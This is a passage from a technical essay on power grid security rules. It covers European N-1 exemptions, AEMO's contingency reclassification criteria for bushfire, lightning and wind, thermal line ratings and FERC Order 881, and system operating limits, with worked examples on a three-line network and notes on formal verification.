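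The other exemption is much wider. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a TSO need not comply with N-1 if the consequences stay within its own control area. Those consequences can include a blackout, since the Guideline's definition of a "local state" covers one that poses no risk to the grids outside.

The methodology limits this exemption to cases where the imbalance between generation and demand does not exceed the reference incident and the damage is acceptable under national legislation or, if there is none, the TSO's internal rules. If further components trip after the first failure, the TSO must also be able to simulate every step until the grid reaches a stable state. ACER calls such a sequence a "verifiable evolving contingency". The simulation requirement is unusually close to what formal verification requires, because the TSO must produce a complete trace with a definite end.

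It also permits schedules that a reader of the one-sentence definition of N-1 would not expect. If the three lines carry 1,200 MW and one trips, the other two carry 600 MW each and trip in turn. The city loses its supply, but the failures spread no further. The European rules allow this schedule if national rules accept the loss of 1,200 MW, the imbalance is within the reference incident and no neighbouring grid is at risk. NERC's planning standard would not, because it prohibits cascading after a single failure. Neighbouring TSOs can also jointly exempt contingencies if the consequences stay within their combined areas and each TSO finds its share acceptable.

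### Probability without a number

The Guideline asked for a common methodology with principles on the probability of contingencies, but neither text gives a probability figure. The rules require a factor to explain an increase in probability, but they don't state how large the increase must be or what the starting level is. Suppose a storm raises the rate of a busbar fault from once in 100 years to once in ten. One TSO could call the tenfold increase significant, while another could answer that the chance of a fault in any given hour is still only about one in 88,000. The TSOs have until the end of 2027 to propose a common method of probabilistic risk assessment.

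Because the classes don't use numerical probabilities, they can also rank failures in the wrong order of likelihood. Two circuits on the same towers in a region with frequent lightning may fail together more often than a new underground cable fails by itself. Yet the TSO lists the cable's failure by default, as an ordinary contingency, and lists the loss of both circuits only if it identifies a factor that makes that loss more likely or finds the consequences unacceptable.

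NERC's table also omits frequencies. It applies one fixed judgment of probability everywhere, so the loss of two circuits on shared towers is a planning event in every American region, however common lightning is there. A European TSO makes that judgment itself and can tighten its limits when a storm approaches. For an expected extreme event, however, such as severe weather that could damage much of the grid, the methodology requires only that the TSO evaluate the consequences and warn its neighbours if an emergency or blackout is possible.

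The fixed table is easier to automate, since a program with a model of the network can generate most of its events. In Europe the program also needs each TSO's factors, the conditions that trigger them and the level of damage the TSO accepts. A TSO that recorded all of this as data could let software update the contingency list with every weather forecast. The software would check schedules against that TSO's own rules, and a regulator would still have to judge whether those rules comply with the Guideline.

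## Changing the list when storms and fires come: Australia's reclassification rules

European TSOs may add a failure to the contingency list when a storm makes it more likely, but each TSO sets its own triggers. In eastern and south-eastern Australia, AEMO applies one published set of triggers to the whole grid. These include a bushfire score, to which a nearby pine plantation adds four points. A program could follow much of this procedure as written, so it shows how much of the judgment behind a contingency list engineers can turn into rules.

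### Credible and non-credible contingencies

Under the National Electricity Rules, a contingency is credible if AEMO considers it reasonably possible in the surrounding circumstances, and non-credible otherwise. AEMO's *Power System Security Guidelines* (2024), operating procedure SO_OP_3715, generally classifies the unplanned trip of any single item of plant as credible. The trip of a busbar, of more than one transmission element or of several generators is normally non-credible, unless the generators share a single connection to the grid. AEMO does not consider non-credible contingencies when it assesses whether the grid is secure.

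A contingency's class also determines what AEMO may do in advance. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules, explains the difference in *Enhancing operational resilience in relation to indistinct events* (2022). To prepare for a credible contingency, AEMO can limit flows, direct generators and buy extra fast reserves. For a non-credible one, it relies on the reserves it already has, controlled load shedding and sometimes special protection schemes.

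Reclassification moves a non-credible contingency into the credible class for as long as abnormal conditions, such as a storm or fire, make it reasonably possible. In the clause as the AEMC (2019) reproduced it, AEMO "must" reclassify once it has decided that the event is reasonably possible. The clause puts no number on that phrase, so the outcome depends on AEMO's criteria. (Western Australia has a separate grid, for which AEMO drafted another procedure, *Credible Contingency Events* (2021).)

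The criteria date back to a bushfire in north-eastern Victoria on 16 January 2007, which tripped two 330 kV lines carrying power towards Melbourne. The eastern grid split into separate parts, and hundreds of thousands of Victorian customers lost supply. The joint loss of the two lines was classed as non-credible, so NEMMCO, which ran the grid before AEMO, was not operating to withstand it. Under a rule change that followed, the operator must publish its criteria, review them at least every two years, notify the market of each reclassification and report on its decisions every six months.

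### Scoring a bushfire

When a fire threatens an easement (the strip of land a transmission line runs through), the network company fills in a form, normally with AEMO.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Source of information | Fire service website only: 0. Fire service confirms a threat: 3 |
| Direction and speed | Fire expected in the easement within an hour: 5. Unknown, but fire within 5 km: 0. No threat to the easement: −10 |
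| Circuits at risk | Two adjacent single-circuit lines: 1. Two circuits on the same towers: 2 |
| Fire weather warning | Extreme: 3. Catastrophic: 6 |
| Vegetation beside the easement | Grassland: 0. Native bush: 2. Plantation: 4 |
| Reconnecting a tripped line | Staff will do it by hand within 5 minutes: −2. They will not: 0. Automatic reclosing not enabled: 3 |

The network company and AEMO may each add their own factors and choose the weights. If the total is 13 or more, AEMO considers reclassification.

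In the three-line network, suppose that lines 1 and 2 share towers through native bush and line 3 takes another route. The fire service confirms a threat to the shared towers (3 points), and the fire should arrive within the hour (5). The two circuits share towers (2), the weather warning is extreme (3), the vegetation is native bush (2), and staff can reclose a tripped line within five minutes (−2). That gives

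3 + 5 + 2 + 3 + 2 − 2 = 13,

which just reaches the threshold. If AEMO reclassifies the joint loss of lines 1 and 2, line 3 must be able to carry the whole flow alone, and the limit falls from 800 MW to 400 MW. (This leaves aside short-term ratings, which the same guidelines cover separately.) Generators on the city's side must then supply the other 400 MW, if there are enough of them.

Small differences change the total. It is 12 with the two lines on separate towers, and 10 without the weather warning. Missing information also lowers it. If nobody knows which way the fire is heading, the total falls to 8, however close the fire is. AEMO's lightning criteria, by contrast, assume the worst case until more information arrives.

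The last row of the form would be hard to program because it lists manual and automatic reclosing under one heading without making clear whether to add their points together. If automatic reclosing is off but staff can reclose by hand, one engineer might enter 3 points and another, scoring the same fire, 3 − 2 = 1. On a day without a weather warning, with the two lines on separate towers, their totals would be 14 and 12, and only one of them would consider reclassification.

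Even an undisputed score of 13 only prompts AEMO to decide whether to reclassify. But if fire crews are spraying retardant from the air on or over the lines, AEMO reclassifies without waiting for a score. Where a corridor contains more than two circuits, the network company scores the two most exposed to the fire front. Once the fire has entered the corridor and nobody can reclose a tripped line, the company assesses every circuit. When fires threaten several corridors at once, AEMO may skip the form and rely on warnings, observers on the ground or drones.

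### Lightning and wind

The lightning criteria require much less judgment. They apply only to double-circuit lines, which carry two circuits on the same towers, because AEMO considers it highly unlikely that lightning will trip two separate lines together. A double-circuit line starts in the category "possible", and while it is there, AEMO does not reclassify the loss of both circuits in any storm. If lightning trips both circuits at once, the line becomes "probable" for three years. A second such trip within that time makes it "proven" until it has gone five years without another.

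Probable and proven lines are on a published list of vulnerable lines. AEMO monitors a zone extending 20 km on either side of each line, and a warning zone extending another 20 km, using a lightning detection service that updates every second. If lightning strikes the ground in the inner zone, AEMO immediately reclassifies the loss of both circuits. If it strikes only in the outer zone, AEMO reclassifies when the storm is moving towards the line. The reclassification ends 30 minutes after the last strike.

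In the three-line network, the permitted flow during a storm depends on history. If lines 1 and 2 have never tripped together in lightning, 800 MW may flow with a storm overhead. After one joint trip, the limit is 400 MW in every nearby storm for the next three years. A program can check a record of past trips far more easily than it can judge what is "reasonably possible", but the grid will normally be unprepared for the first joint failure on any line. Some judgments are still left to people. A network company can report that a line has deteriorated, which makes it proven at once, and somebody must decide whether a past trip was an "exceptional event" that does not count.

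For wind, AEMO uses the Bureau of Meteorology's classes. Gusts below 125 km/h are damaging, those from 125 to 164 km/h are destructive, and those from 165 to 224 km/h are very destructive. AEMO's table also lists sustained wind speeds, which start at 63 km/h for the damaging class.

AEMO's *List of Wind Vulnerable Transmission Lines* covers a small set of double-circuit lines whose wind ratings are below the standard for their region. AEMO reclassifies their loss when the Bureau has confirmed the wind class and the district, and the wind exceeds the network company's trigger level. For all other lines, AEMO decides case by case. It also has to consider the harm its precautions might cause, because disconnecting customers during a flood can stop the water pumps that emergency services need.

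Nine more appendices cover hazards including floods, solar storms, social unrest and cyber attacks. One of them requires AEMO to consider, after any non-credible contingency, whether it could recur. If AEMO cannot get enough assurance that the cause is gone, it reclassifies the contingency as credible.

AEMO announces each reclassification in a market notice that names the event, the region, the abnormal conditions and any constraints it has applied. It issues another notice to cancel the reclassification when the risk has passed. For fires, AEMO relies on the network company's advice that the risk has passed, which may be based on the fire front having moved through, the wind having dropped or the score having fallen below 13. AEMO may also depart from all of these criteria if it considers this necessary for security, but it must then report that it did so.

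### A storm without named lines

On 28 September 2016 tornadoes damaged transmission lines in South Australia, and the whole state lost supply. ECD Online's *Voltage collapse the cause of SA blackout* (2016) reported AEMO's preliminary finding that five line faults within 88 seconds had caused six voltage disturbances. Nine of the 13 wind farms online did not ride through the disturbances, meaning they cut their output when the voltage dipped. The interconnector with Victoria then dropped out, according to SBS's *Blackout report points to wind farm issues*.

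Kane Thornton, who headed a trade body for renewable energy, said no grid in the world is designed for the rapid loss of three major lines. N-1 does not require grids to withstand that. The dispute afterwards was over whether the rules let AEMO prepare for more than N-1 on a day of severe weather, and the energy regulator found that market bodies interpreted the rules very differently.

The rules at the time defined a contingency as the likely failure or removal from service of generating units or transmission elements. A wind farm that cuts its output without failing does not fit that definition well. Operators also cannot know in advance which towers a storm will bring down. A region with only 40 lines can lose three of them in 9,880 ways, and there may be no affordable schedule that withstands them all.

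In 2022 the AEMC changed the rules to cover "indistinct events", threats that nobody can tie to particular assets in advance. The definition of a contingency now includes sudden, unplanned changes in output, consumption or power flow. Energy ministers had proposed a separate framework for these events, but the AEMC extended the existing one, partly so that AEMO would not have to choose between two frameworks during an emergency. AEMO must follow its published criteria where practicable and explain any departures. The revised criteria took effect in March 2023.

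If AEMO can name the lines or generators in danger, it now classes the risk as specific and applies constraints tailored to their loss. Otherwise, it classes the risk as widespread and takes whatever measures it considers reasonable, which may include limiting flows between regions, recalling equipment from maintenance or disconnecting customers in advance.

On 17 October 2024, AEMO reclassified a widespread wind risk in South Australia at 18:30 and invoked a constraint on the interconnector with Victoria. WattClarity's *Destructive Winds disrupt (and damage) transmission network in South Australia* (2024) reproduced the market notice and described the measure as a buffer in case of a calamity in the state. WattClarity's *(Initial) Replay of Thursday evening 17th October 2024 in SA* (2024) showed that several wind farms unexpectedly lost output from about 18:45.

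AEMO limited the flow directly, instead of adding named failures to the list and calculating a limit from them as in N-1. A verifier can check that a schedule respects such a limit, but not that the limit is low enough, because nobody has specified which failures it should cover.

South Australia previously had a standing arrangement for the same hazard, called a protected event. A protected event is a non-credible contingency that AEMO may prepare for in advance because the Reliability Panel, a body under the AEMC, has weighed the costs and benefits and agreed. According to AEMC's *Revoking the SA protected event* (2023), the Panel declared this one in June 2019. It covered the loss of multiple transmission elements, causing generators to disconnect, during periods when the Bureau forecast destructive winds in the state.

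The Panel revoked South Australia's destructive winds protected event with effect from 30 March 2024, just before a new line to New South Wales was expected to connect. In *Reliability Panel publishes final decision repeal South Australian destructive winds protected event*, the AEMC explained that the old controls would probably restrict flows too much once the line was in service, and that the reformed reclassification process called for a new approach. The protected event was based on an explicit comparison of costs and benefits, whereas a reclassification relies on AEMO's judgment on the day and is reviewed afterwards.

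### How often the reclassified event happens

AEMO has published a review of its reclassifications every six months for years. The latest on its *Power system reclassification events* page appeared on 6 August 2026 and covers November 2025 to April 2026. AEMO's *Review of Power System Reclassification Events* (2018) and its 2019 successor give the causes of reclassifications over two winters and the number of times the reclassified contingency then occurred.

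| Cause | May–Oct 2017: reclassified | Occurred | May–Oct 2018: reclassified | Occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bushfires | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Lightning | 180 | 2 | 224 | 0 |
| Other | 27 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 209 | 3 | 280 | 0 |

Reclassifications are more common in summer. The total ranged from 563 to 820 across the five summer half-years between November 2018 and April 2023, according to the 2020, 2021 and 2023 reviews. It was 333 in winter 2020 and 373 in winter 2021, according to the 2022 review.

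Two of the three hits in 2017 were pairs of lines, one in Tasmania and one in Queensland, that tripped together in thunderstorms. The third was a pair of wind farms in Victoria that disconnected together on 2 September. They had also disconnected together after a fault on 29 July, and AEMO had reclassified their joint loss two days later.

Three out of 209 is a hit rate of only 1.4 per cent, but lightning reclassifications are short, so the risk per hour can still be high. The first 50 on AEMO's 2017 list lasted about three hours on average, so 180 of them come to roughly 540 hours. Two joint trips in that time is one every 270 hours. A line that has tripped once in three years has a long-run rate of about one trip in 26,000 hours, so the trip rate during the storms AEMO picked out was roughly a hundred times higher. Because this estimate rests on only two trips, the true rate could easily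 be an eighth of it or nearly four times as high, but even the low figure is a clear increase in risk. The precaution itself does not distort the estimate, since reducing the flow on a line does not keep lightning away from it.

Whether the precautions were worthwhile depends on their cost as well as the hit rate. At two hits in 180, a lightning precaution pays for itself only if the damage it prevents in a hit costs at least 90 times as much as the precaution. In 2017 the precautions often cost nothing, because only 18 of the 209 reclassifications led to constraints that changed the schedule. For example, lowering the three-line network's limit to 400 MW has no effect if the network is carrying 350 MW when the storm arrives.

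It also does not show what the criteria missed. In the same six months, 30 non-credible contingencies occurred, and AEMO had a reclassification in force for only three of them. It reclassified eight of the other 27 afterwards, in case they recurred. Some of the remaining 19 may have come without any warning that a better criterion could have used, and the total of 27 does not separate these from failures of the criteria.

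These figures barely test the bushfire threshold of 13. There were eight bushfire reclassifications in the two winters and no hits. To judge the threshold, an analyst would need the scores of all the fires that AEMO assessed, including those that scored 9 or 12, and a record of which lines then tripped. These data should exist, because AEMO's procedure requires an individual record of each decision not to reclassify for fire, but the half-yearly reports have to explain only the decisions to reclassify. The reports conclude that AEMO applied the criteria correctly, which could be true every year even if the threshold were badly chosen.

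The counts are also higher than the number of independent trials. On 6 August 2017, AEMO made seven lightning reclassifications for four pairs of lines in Queensland and Victoria, because lightning returned to three of the pairs that evening.

### The list as a function of conditions

In the N-1 formula, the contingency list C and the operating conditions W were separate blanks. Reclassification connects them. Let C₀ be the failures that are always credible, N the non-credible ones, and r(c, w) a rule that equals 1 when conditions w make contingency c reasonably possible. Then

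C(w) = C₀ ∪ {c in N : r(c, w) = 1}.

In the three-line network, the flow limit is 800 MW when r is 0 for the joint loss of lines 1 and 2, and 400 MW when r is 1. The conditions w must now include lightning strikes, weather warnings, the history of each line and the advice of fire crews, as well as demand and generation.

| Hazard | Inputs a program could read | Inputs that need a person |
|---|---|---|
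| Bushfire | Weather warning, vegetation, tower layout, distance to the fire | Confirmation from the fire service, extra factors and their weights, the decision at 13 points |
| Lightning | Strike positions, list of vulnerable lines, time since the last strike | Whether a past trip was exceptional, whether a line has deteriorated |
| Wind on vulnerable lines | Wind class, district, trigger level for each line | Confirmation with the Bureau |
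| Repeat of a recent failure | The fact that it occurred | Whether anyone has fixed the cause |
| Widespread risk | Warnings and forecasts | Whether to act, which measures to take and how strict to make them |

The lightning rules are nearly ready for a machine to apply, but the fire rules are not. A model of fire spread could estimate the fire's arrival time, which carries more points than any other factor except a catastrophic warning. For the remaining inputs, an engineer can let a person enter yes or no and have the verifier take the answer as given, but the guarantee then depends on that answer being right. A controller built to minimise cost should not supply the fire forecast, because under AEMO's form an uncertain forecast lowers the score and so permits a cheaper schedule.

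A change to the list can also make a flow insecure while every line is still in service, so 800 MW may be secure at 18:29 but not at 18:30. A controller checked only against the list in force at each moment could run at 800 MW until the notice arrives, even if the city's own generators need an hour to start. The specification must therefore either allow the schedule time to comply with a new list or require the controller to keep enough generation ready before the storm reaches the line.

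## How much current a line may carry: thermal ratings

Weather affects both the contingency list and the limits L in the N-1 formula. The calculations for the three-line network have treated each line's limits, 400 MW continuously and 480 MW for 15 minutes, as fixed. In practice, a line's owner calculates these limits from a model of how the wire heats and cools, after choosing which weather conditions to assume.

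### Why a line has a limit

If a hot conductor sags too far, current can jump to whatever is below, as it did to trees before the August 2003 blackout. The US electrical safety code sets minimum clearances. PJM runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic states and part of the Midwest, and its *Guide for Determination of Bare Overhead Transmission Conductors* (2022) recommends adding 3 feet to these for most lines.

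Heat also weakens the metal permanently. The most common conductors have hardened aluminium wires around a steel core, and the aluminium starts to soften at 93 °C, though the effect is negligible below 100 °C. In Drake, a widely used conductor 28 mm thick, aluminium provides 44 per cent of the strength, so if the aluminium loses a fifth of its strength, the conductor loses 9 per cent. PJM accepts a loss of up to 10 per cent of a conductor's strength. Over 35 years of typical loading, it expects Drake to lose no strength if the owner sets the temperature limit at 130 °C, and 8 per cent if the limit is 180 °C.

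A switch or transformer at the end of a line may have a lower rating than the conductor. That equipment then sets the line's limit, and a cooler conductor does not raise it.

### The heat balance

IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, publishes the usual method as Standard 738. A conductor settles at a steady temperature when the heat going in equals the heat going out:

I²R + q_s = q_c + q_r.

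Here I is the current, R the conductor's resistance per metre and q_s the heat from the sun. Moving air carries away q_c, and the conductor radiates q_r. Setting the conductor at its highest permitted temperature and solving for the current gives the rating:

I = √((q_c + q_r − q_s) / R).

In a light wind, the cooling term is

q_c = K (1.01 + 1.35 Re^0.52) k (T_c − T_a),

where T_c and T_a are the temperatures of the conductor and the air, k is the air's thermal conductivity, and K is 1 for wind blowing straight across the line. Re, the Reynolds number, rises in proportion to wind speed. The standard has a second formula for stronger winds and a third for still air, and engineers use whichever gives the most cooling.

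The data for the Drake conductor in the example below come from *Sensitivity Analysis of Dynamic Line Rating for ACSR Conductors using IEEE-738* (Singh, Mishra and colleagues, 2026). The conductor is allowed to reach 100 °C, where its resistance is 0.0000939 ohms per metre. The line is in the sun on a clear June morning at 30 degrees north, and a breeze of 0.61 metres per second (2 feet per second) blows across it.

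| Watts per metre | Hot day, 35 °C | Cool day, 22 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Heat carried away by the air | 88.9 | 106.8 |
| Heat radiated | 41.5 | 47.2 |
| Heat from the sun | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Left for the current to supply | 108.0 | 131.6 |
| Rating | 1,072 amperes | 1,184 amperes |

At 230 kV, 1,072 amperes comes to 427 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 400 MW of useful power, so Drake would suit the lines in the three-line network. The cool day raises the rating by 10 per cent, to 440 MW, and the N-1 limit rises in proportion, from 800 to 880 MW.

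The result depends heavily on the breeze, which at 2 km/h is slower than walking pace. The same calculation with and without it gives these ratings in amperes:

| Conditions | Breeze of 0.61 m/s | Still air |
|---|---|---|
| Day, 40 °C | 1,025 | 793 |
| Day, 35 °C | 1,072 | 839 |
| Day, 22 °C | 1,184 | 948 |
| Night, 25 °C | 1,258 | 1,046 |

A line can therefore carry less current on a still day at 22 °C than on a breezy day at 40 °C. If the breeze blows along the line, the wind-direction factor K drops to about 0.39 and the wind formula gives less cooling than the still-air formula, so the still-air rating applies.

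Singh and colleagues calculated Drake's rating at 832 combinations of weather and daylight. On average, each extra metre per second of wind added between 92 and 124 amperes, depending on the air temperature and the sun. That average covers winds up to 15 metres per second, and the rating rises much faster in light wind. In the table above, the first 0.6 metres per second or so adds 233 amperes on the hot day, a rate of about 380 amperes per metre per second. They also fitted a linear formula that explains over 93 per cent of the variation. But a straight line through a curve that flattens like this one will overstate the rating in still air, where an error is most dangerous, so the simpler formula would be risky to use in a verifier.

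Weather also varies along a line. *Leveraging the Existing German Transmission Grid with Dynamic Line Rating* (2023) divides the map into weather cells, calculates a rating for each stretch of line and applies the lowest to the whole line. A single stretch in a sheltered valley can therefore limit a line that is windy everywhere else.

### Kinds of rating

| Rating | Weather the engineer puts in | How often it changes |
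|---|---|---|
| Static | One fixed set of unfavourable conditions | Only when the owner revises it |
| Seasonal | A fixed air temperature for each season | With the season |
| Ambient-adjusted | Forecast air temperature, with no sun at night; assumed wind stays fixed | At least hourly |
| Dynamic | Forecasts or measurements that can also include wind, sunshine, and the line's sag or tension | At least hourly |

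Each kind of rating can have a continuous version and an emergency version. PJM's normal rating is continuous, its emergency rating applies for up to 24 hours, and its "load dump" rating applies for up to 15 minutes. In practice, PJM tries to bring a line back below its normal rating within four hours. The short-term ratings give operators time to act after a failure.

Only the 15-minute rating depends on how long a conductor takes to heat up. PJM's engineers point out that emergency ratings for longer periods are all essentially the same, and that the only way to raise them is to accept more risk. PJM assumes still air for the normal rating and a wind of 1.5 knots (0.77 metres per second) for the emergency rating. With the other inputs from the hot-day example, those assumptions give ratings of 839 and 1,127 amperes. The emergency rating is about a third higher entirely because of the assumed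 wind, since the conductor's permitted temperature is the same in both cases.

### Who chooses the weather

IEEE's standard contains the equations but does not recommend weather conditions. The line's owner chooses those and the maximum conductor temperature. PJM's guide is voluntary, and PJM's engineers describe the choice of weather conditions as a matter of "considerable engineering judgment".

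When PJM compared its rating spreadsheet with two commercial programs, the results for Drake differed by less than 1 per cent. Changing the assumed wind within the same program can make a much larger difference. On the hot day, the rating is 839 amperes in still air and 1,072 in a light breeze. If 1,072 amperes corresponds to 400 MW, then 839 corresponds to 313 MW, and using the lower rating reduces the N-1 limit from 800 to 626 MW.

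PJM's assumptions come from a 1973 task force that used hourly weather records for Pittsburgh and Washington from 1949 to 1964. Anemometers of the time often did not turn until the wind reached two or three knots, so the records showed too many calm hours. On the advice of the weather records centre, the engineers spread those hours over zero, one and two knots, the wind speeds that determine the rating. The resulting frequencies are almost exactly in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5, which suggests a rule of thumb.

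The task force estimated that a conductor would spend 350 hours of its 35-year life in emergency conditions. For those hours, the task force accepted a 1 per cent risk that the wind would be lighter than assumed. Lighter wind could make a common 230 kV conductor run about 30 °C too hot and sag an extra 2 feet, which the 3-foot margin would absorb. If the task force had assumed a three-knot wind, the conductor could have run as much as 104 °C too hot.

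The 1 per cent risk is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guide. The guide explains the risk using a wind of 1 knot but lists 1.5 knots among its inputs. The higher wind speed raises the rating of a Drake conductor by about 9 per cent. In PJM's frequency tables, winds of 0 or 1 knot occur in 1.8 per cent of summer daytime hours and 4.8 per cent of summer night hours.

Later groups kept the assumptions. In 2000 the engineers expected, based on anecdotal information, that new weather data would lead to the same conclusions, and a 2009 group agreed. The 2022 group called the data old and not geographically diverse. It recommended a review that accounts for climate change, but left that review for a later revision.

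### FERC Order 881

In December 2021 FERC issued Order 881, *Managing Transmission Line Ratings*, which requires US transmission providers to use ambient-adjusted ratings for service over the next ten days and seasonal ratings for longer periods. Each ambient-adjusted rating applies for no more than an hour. Owners must calculate ratings in steps of 5 °F, from 10 °F below the coldest temperature on record to 10 °F above the hottest, and define at least four seasons. The order also requires emergency ratings, but it does not require ratings to account for wind.

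Compliance was due in July 2025, but FERC granted several extensions. California's grid operator got one so it could coordinate the software with two market changes (FERC, 2025). New England got a 17-month delay, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Approves Implementation Delay for ISO-NE Order 881 Compliance*. MISO has until 31 December 2028 at the latest, one of the longest extensions FERC has granted. MISO's independent market monitor estimates that the lack of temperature-adjusted and emergency ratings cost customers an extra half a billion dollars between 2023 and 2024.

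On 4 March 2026, PJM began adjusting its line ratings hourly, using temperature forecasts for 47 regions up to ten days ahead, according to T&D World's *PJM Implements Ambient-Air Adjusted Transmission Line Ratings Under FERC Order 881*. PJM had already used temperature-adjusted ratings for years, so the main change was how often they are updated. Elsewhere, the deadlines for complying with the order were April 2026 for New York, September 2026 for SPP (which covers the central plains), and December 2026 for California and New England, according to Burns & McDonnell's *Smart Budgeting Can Keep Utilities Ahead of FERC 881 Compliance Curve*.

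Dynamic ratings remain optional. FERC's *Implementation of Dynamic Line Ratings* (2024), an advance notice that comes before a formal proposal, outlined a requirement for ratings to account for the sun's position and forecast cloud, and for forecast wind on certain lines. FERC received dozens of comments with mixed advice on how fast to move, and RTO Insider's page on the case, *RM24-6*, listed nothing after them in February 2026. *FERC eyes ‘grid-enhancing technology’ incentives* (Howland, 2026) reported that FERC's chairman said in July 2026 that the agency was considering incentives for "grid-enhancing technology", a category that includes dynamic ratings.

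Some companies are going ahead anyway. With a $13.7 million federal award, Entergy is using drones to install more than 600 sensors on 1,125 miles of line in Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi, according to T&D World's *Entergy Deploys Advanced Transmission Technology Across 1,125 Miles of Existing Lines*. The sensors measure the weather and the conductor's temperature and sag, so operators can check the heat model against the conductor's actual condition.

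### When the adjusted rating is higher, and when it is lower

US Department of Energy researchers found that cold, windy weather raises a line's usable capacity by 10 to 40 per cent, according to T&D World. *Uncertainty Assessment of Dynamic Thermal Line Rating for Operational Use* (2022) examined a line between Obersielach and Podlog, on the border of Austria and Slovenia, with a static limit of 645 amperes. The dynamic rating was well above that limit most of the time. Measured wind averaged about 1 metre per second more than the forecast, so the forecast erred on the safe side on average, though it may not have done so in calm hours.

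Adjusted ratings can also be lower than static ones. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which extreme heat reduced capacity below the static limit. PJM's summer planning rating assumes 35 °C, a temperature exceeded about 1 per cent of the time. At 40 °C, Drake's rating drops by 4 per cent. In the three-line network, that means 382 MW per line and an N-1 limit of 765 MW, so an operator using the static rating would schedule 35 MW too much.

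PJM's winter planning rating assumes an air temperature of 10 °C. PJM calls this very conservative because winter air is that cold or colder over 88 per cent of the time, but in up to 12 per cent of winter hours the air is warmer than the rating assumes. On a 20 °C winter afternoon in still air, a Drake conductor can carry about 7 per cent less current than at 10 °C. Hourly ratings also correct for these warmer hours.

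Ambient-adjusted ratings are more worrying on summer nights. They rise after sunset because the air cools and the sun is gone, but the wind often drops too. In the table of Drake ratings, the rating for a 25 °C night is 1,258 amperes with the usual breeze but 1,046 in still air, which is below the hot-day rating. T&D World describes engineering guidance that assumes less wind at night, as low as zero where the daytime assumption is 2 feet per second. An owner who adjusts for temperature but not for wind may therefore publish a night rating that is less accurate than the static one it replaced.

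### What a proof against a rating establishes

Suppose a verifier proves that no listed outage will put more than 440 MW on any line in the three-line network on the cool day. The proof limits the calculated flows, but it guarantees that the conductors will stay clear of the trees only if the air is no warmer than 22 °C, a breeze crosses every span, and the lines hang where the drawings show them.

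At a total flow of 880 MW, if one line trips and the air then goes still, each surviving conductor will heat towards 132 °C within about an hour. Because still air affects both lines at once, N-1 gives little protection against it.

An engineer can make the assumption visible by writing the limit as a conductor temperature and moving the wind into the operating conditions W:

for every w in W and every c in C, T_c(x, c, w) ≤ 100 °C.

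Given the heat model, the verifier can then prove a property of the wire, but someone still has to decide which winds to include in W. If W includes still air, the cool-day limit is 707 MW, lower than the 800 MW that the static rating allowed on a hot day with a breeze. Most of the extra capacity in an adjusted rating is available only if the specification allows some chance that the wind will drop.

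PJM's 1 per cent is one such tolerance, and the yearly risk it allows depends on how often operators use the emergency rating. The task force's 350 hours in 35 years average ten hours a year. If each hour carries a 1 per cent chance of too little wind, the method of Dalrymple and colleagues guarantees a year without an overheated line with a probability of about 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent. If a cost-minimising controller used the emergency rating for 500 hours a year, the guarantee would fall below 1 per cent, even though the controller stayed within the rating throughout. PJM limits how long each emergency may last, but a specification for an automatic controller would also need to limit the total hours per year, because the rating was acceptable partly because of that total.

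## Limits on whole parts of the grid: system operating limits

A rating protects a single line from overheating. A grid can fail even when every line is below its rating, because two kinds of failure depend on the total power carried by a group of lines.

One way the grid can fail is loss of synchronism. All the generators in an alternating-current grid turn in step. During a short circuit, a nearby generator cannot deliver its power, so it speeds up until breakers disconnect the fault a fraction of a second later. If the remaining lines are too weak to pull the generator back into step, it has to disconnect.

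The other is voltage collapse. Power flowing down a long line lowers the voltage at the far end. Equipment that needs constant power then draws more current, which lowers the voltage further. Normally the voltage settles at a slightly lower level. Above a certain flow, it keeps falling until customers lose supply.

Engineers guard against both by capping the total flow over the group of lines, which they call a path or interface.

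### SOLs and IROLs

In North America, these caps are one kind of system operating limit (SOL). *System Operating Limits* (2023), from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body under NERC, gives the definition in force since 1 April 2024. SOLs are all the equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits that operators use to assess the state of the grid, in specified configurations, before and after a contingency.

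An interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL) is an SOL whose breach could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading that harms the wider grid. Each IROL has a time limit, Tv, which is the longest a breach may last before the risk to other areas becomes unacceptable. Tv cannot exceed 30 minutes.

Under the older concept, an SOL was a value from a study. As long as operators stayed below it, the grid was supposed to perform acceptably before and after a failure, according to NERC's *ERO Enterprise Joint IROL Activity Report* (2024). Since 2017, operators have had to assess both states directly, at least every 30 minutes, and the new definition reflects that practice. Software can compare calculated flows and voltages with their limits, but many operators still rely on a value from a study for stability.

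### How engineers find the number

Reliability coordinators, which oversee security over wide regions, write the method for setting these limits, and NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon* (FAC-011-4) specifies what it must cover. Engineers start from study cases that vary the power transfer, customer demand, generation and lines out of service. For each case, they simulate the contingencies they expect to be most severe and raise the transfer until the grid fails a criterion. The criteria must cover voltage stability, the dip in voltage just after a fault, generators staying in step, and how quickly oscillations die away. Engineers then subtract any margin and publish the limit as a single number or a table of numbers for different conditions.

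The three-line network can show how voltage sets such a limit. The earlier figures assumed that the city's voltage stays near normal, which is reasonable for short lines. Now suppose the lines are 180 km long and run at 230 kV, with a reactance (the main part of their impedance) of half an ohm per kilometre. The power stations hold their end at 230 kV, the city's demand does not fall when the voltage drops, and resistance is negligible. The most power the lines can deliver is then

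P_max = E² / (2X),

where E is the voltage at the power stations and X is the combined reactance of the lines in service. Each line has 90 ohms, so three in parallel have 30 and two have 45. That gives 882 MW with three lines and 588 MW with two.

At a total flow of 600 MW, each line carries 200 MW, half its rating, and the city's voltage is 93 per cent of normal. If one line trips, the other two cannot deliver 600 MW at any voltage, and the city's supply collapses, even though the flow was below the 800 MW N-1 limit calculated from ratings alone.

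Suppose the coordinator requires a 5 per cent margin below the collapse point and a voltage of at least 90 per cent after the trip. The second column of the table adds a 235-megavar capacitor bank in the city (megavars measure reactive power, which supports voltage). Half of the bank is always in service, and the other half switches on automatically when a line trips.

| Total flow in MW | No capacitors | With the capacitor bank |
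|---|---|---|
| Collapse point after one line trips | 588 | 735 |
| Collapse point less 5 per cent | 558 | 698 |
| Highest flow that keeps the city at 90 per cent | 461 | 734 |
| Limit | 461 | 698 |

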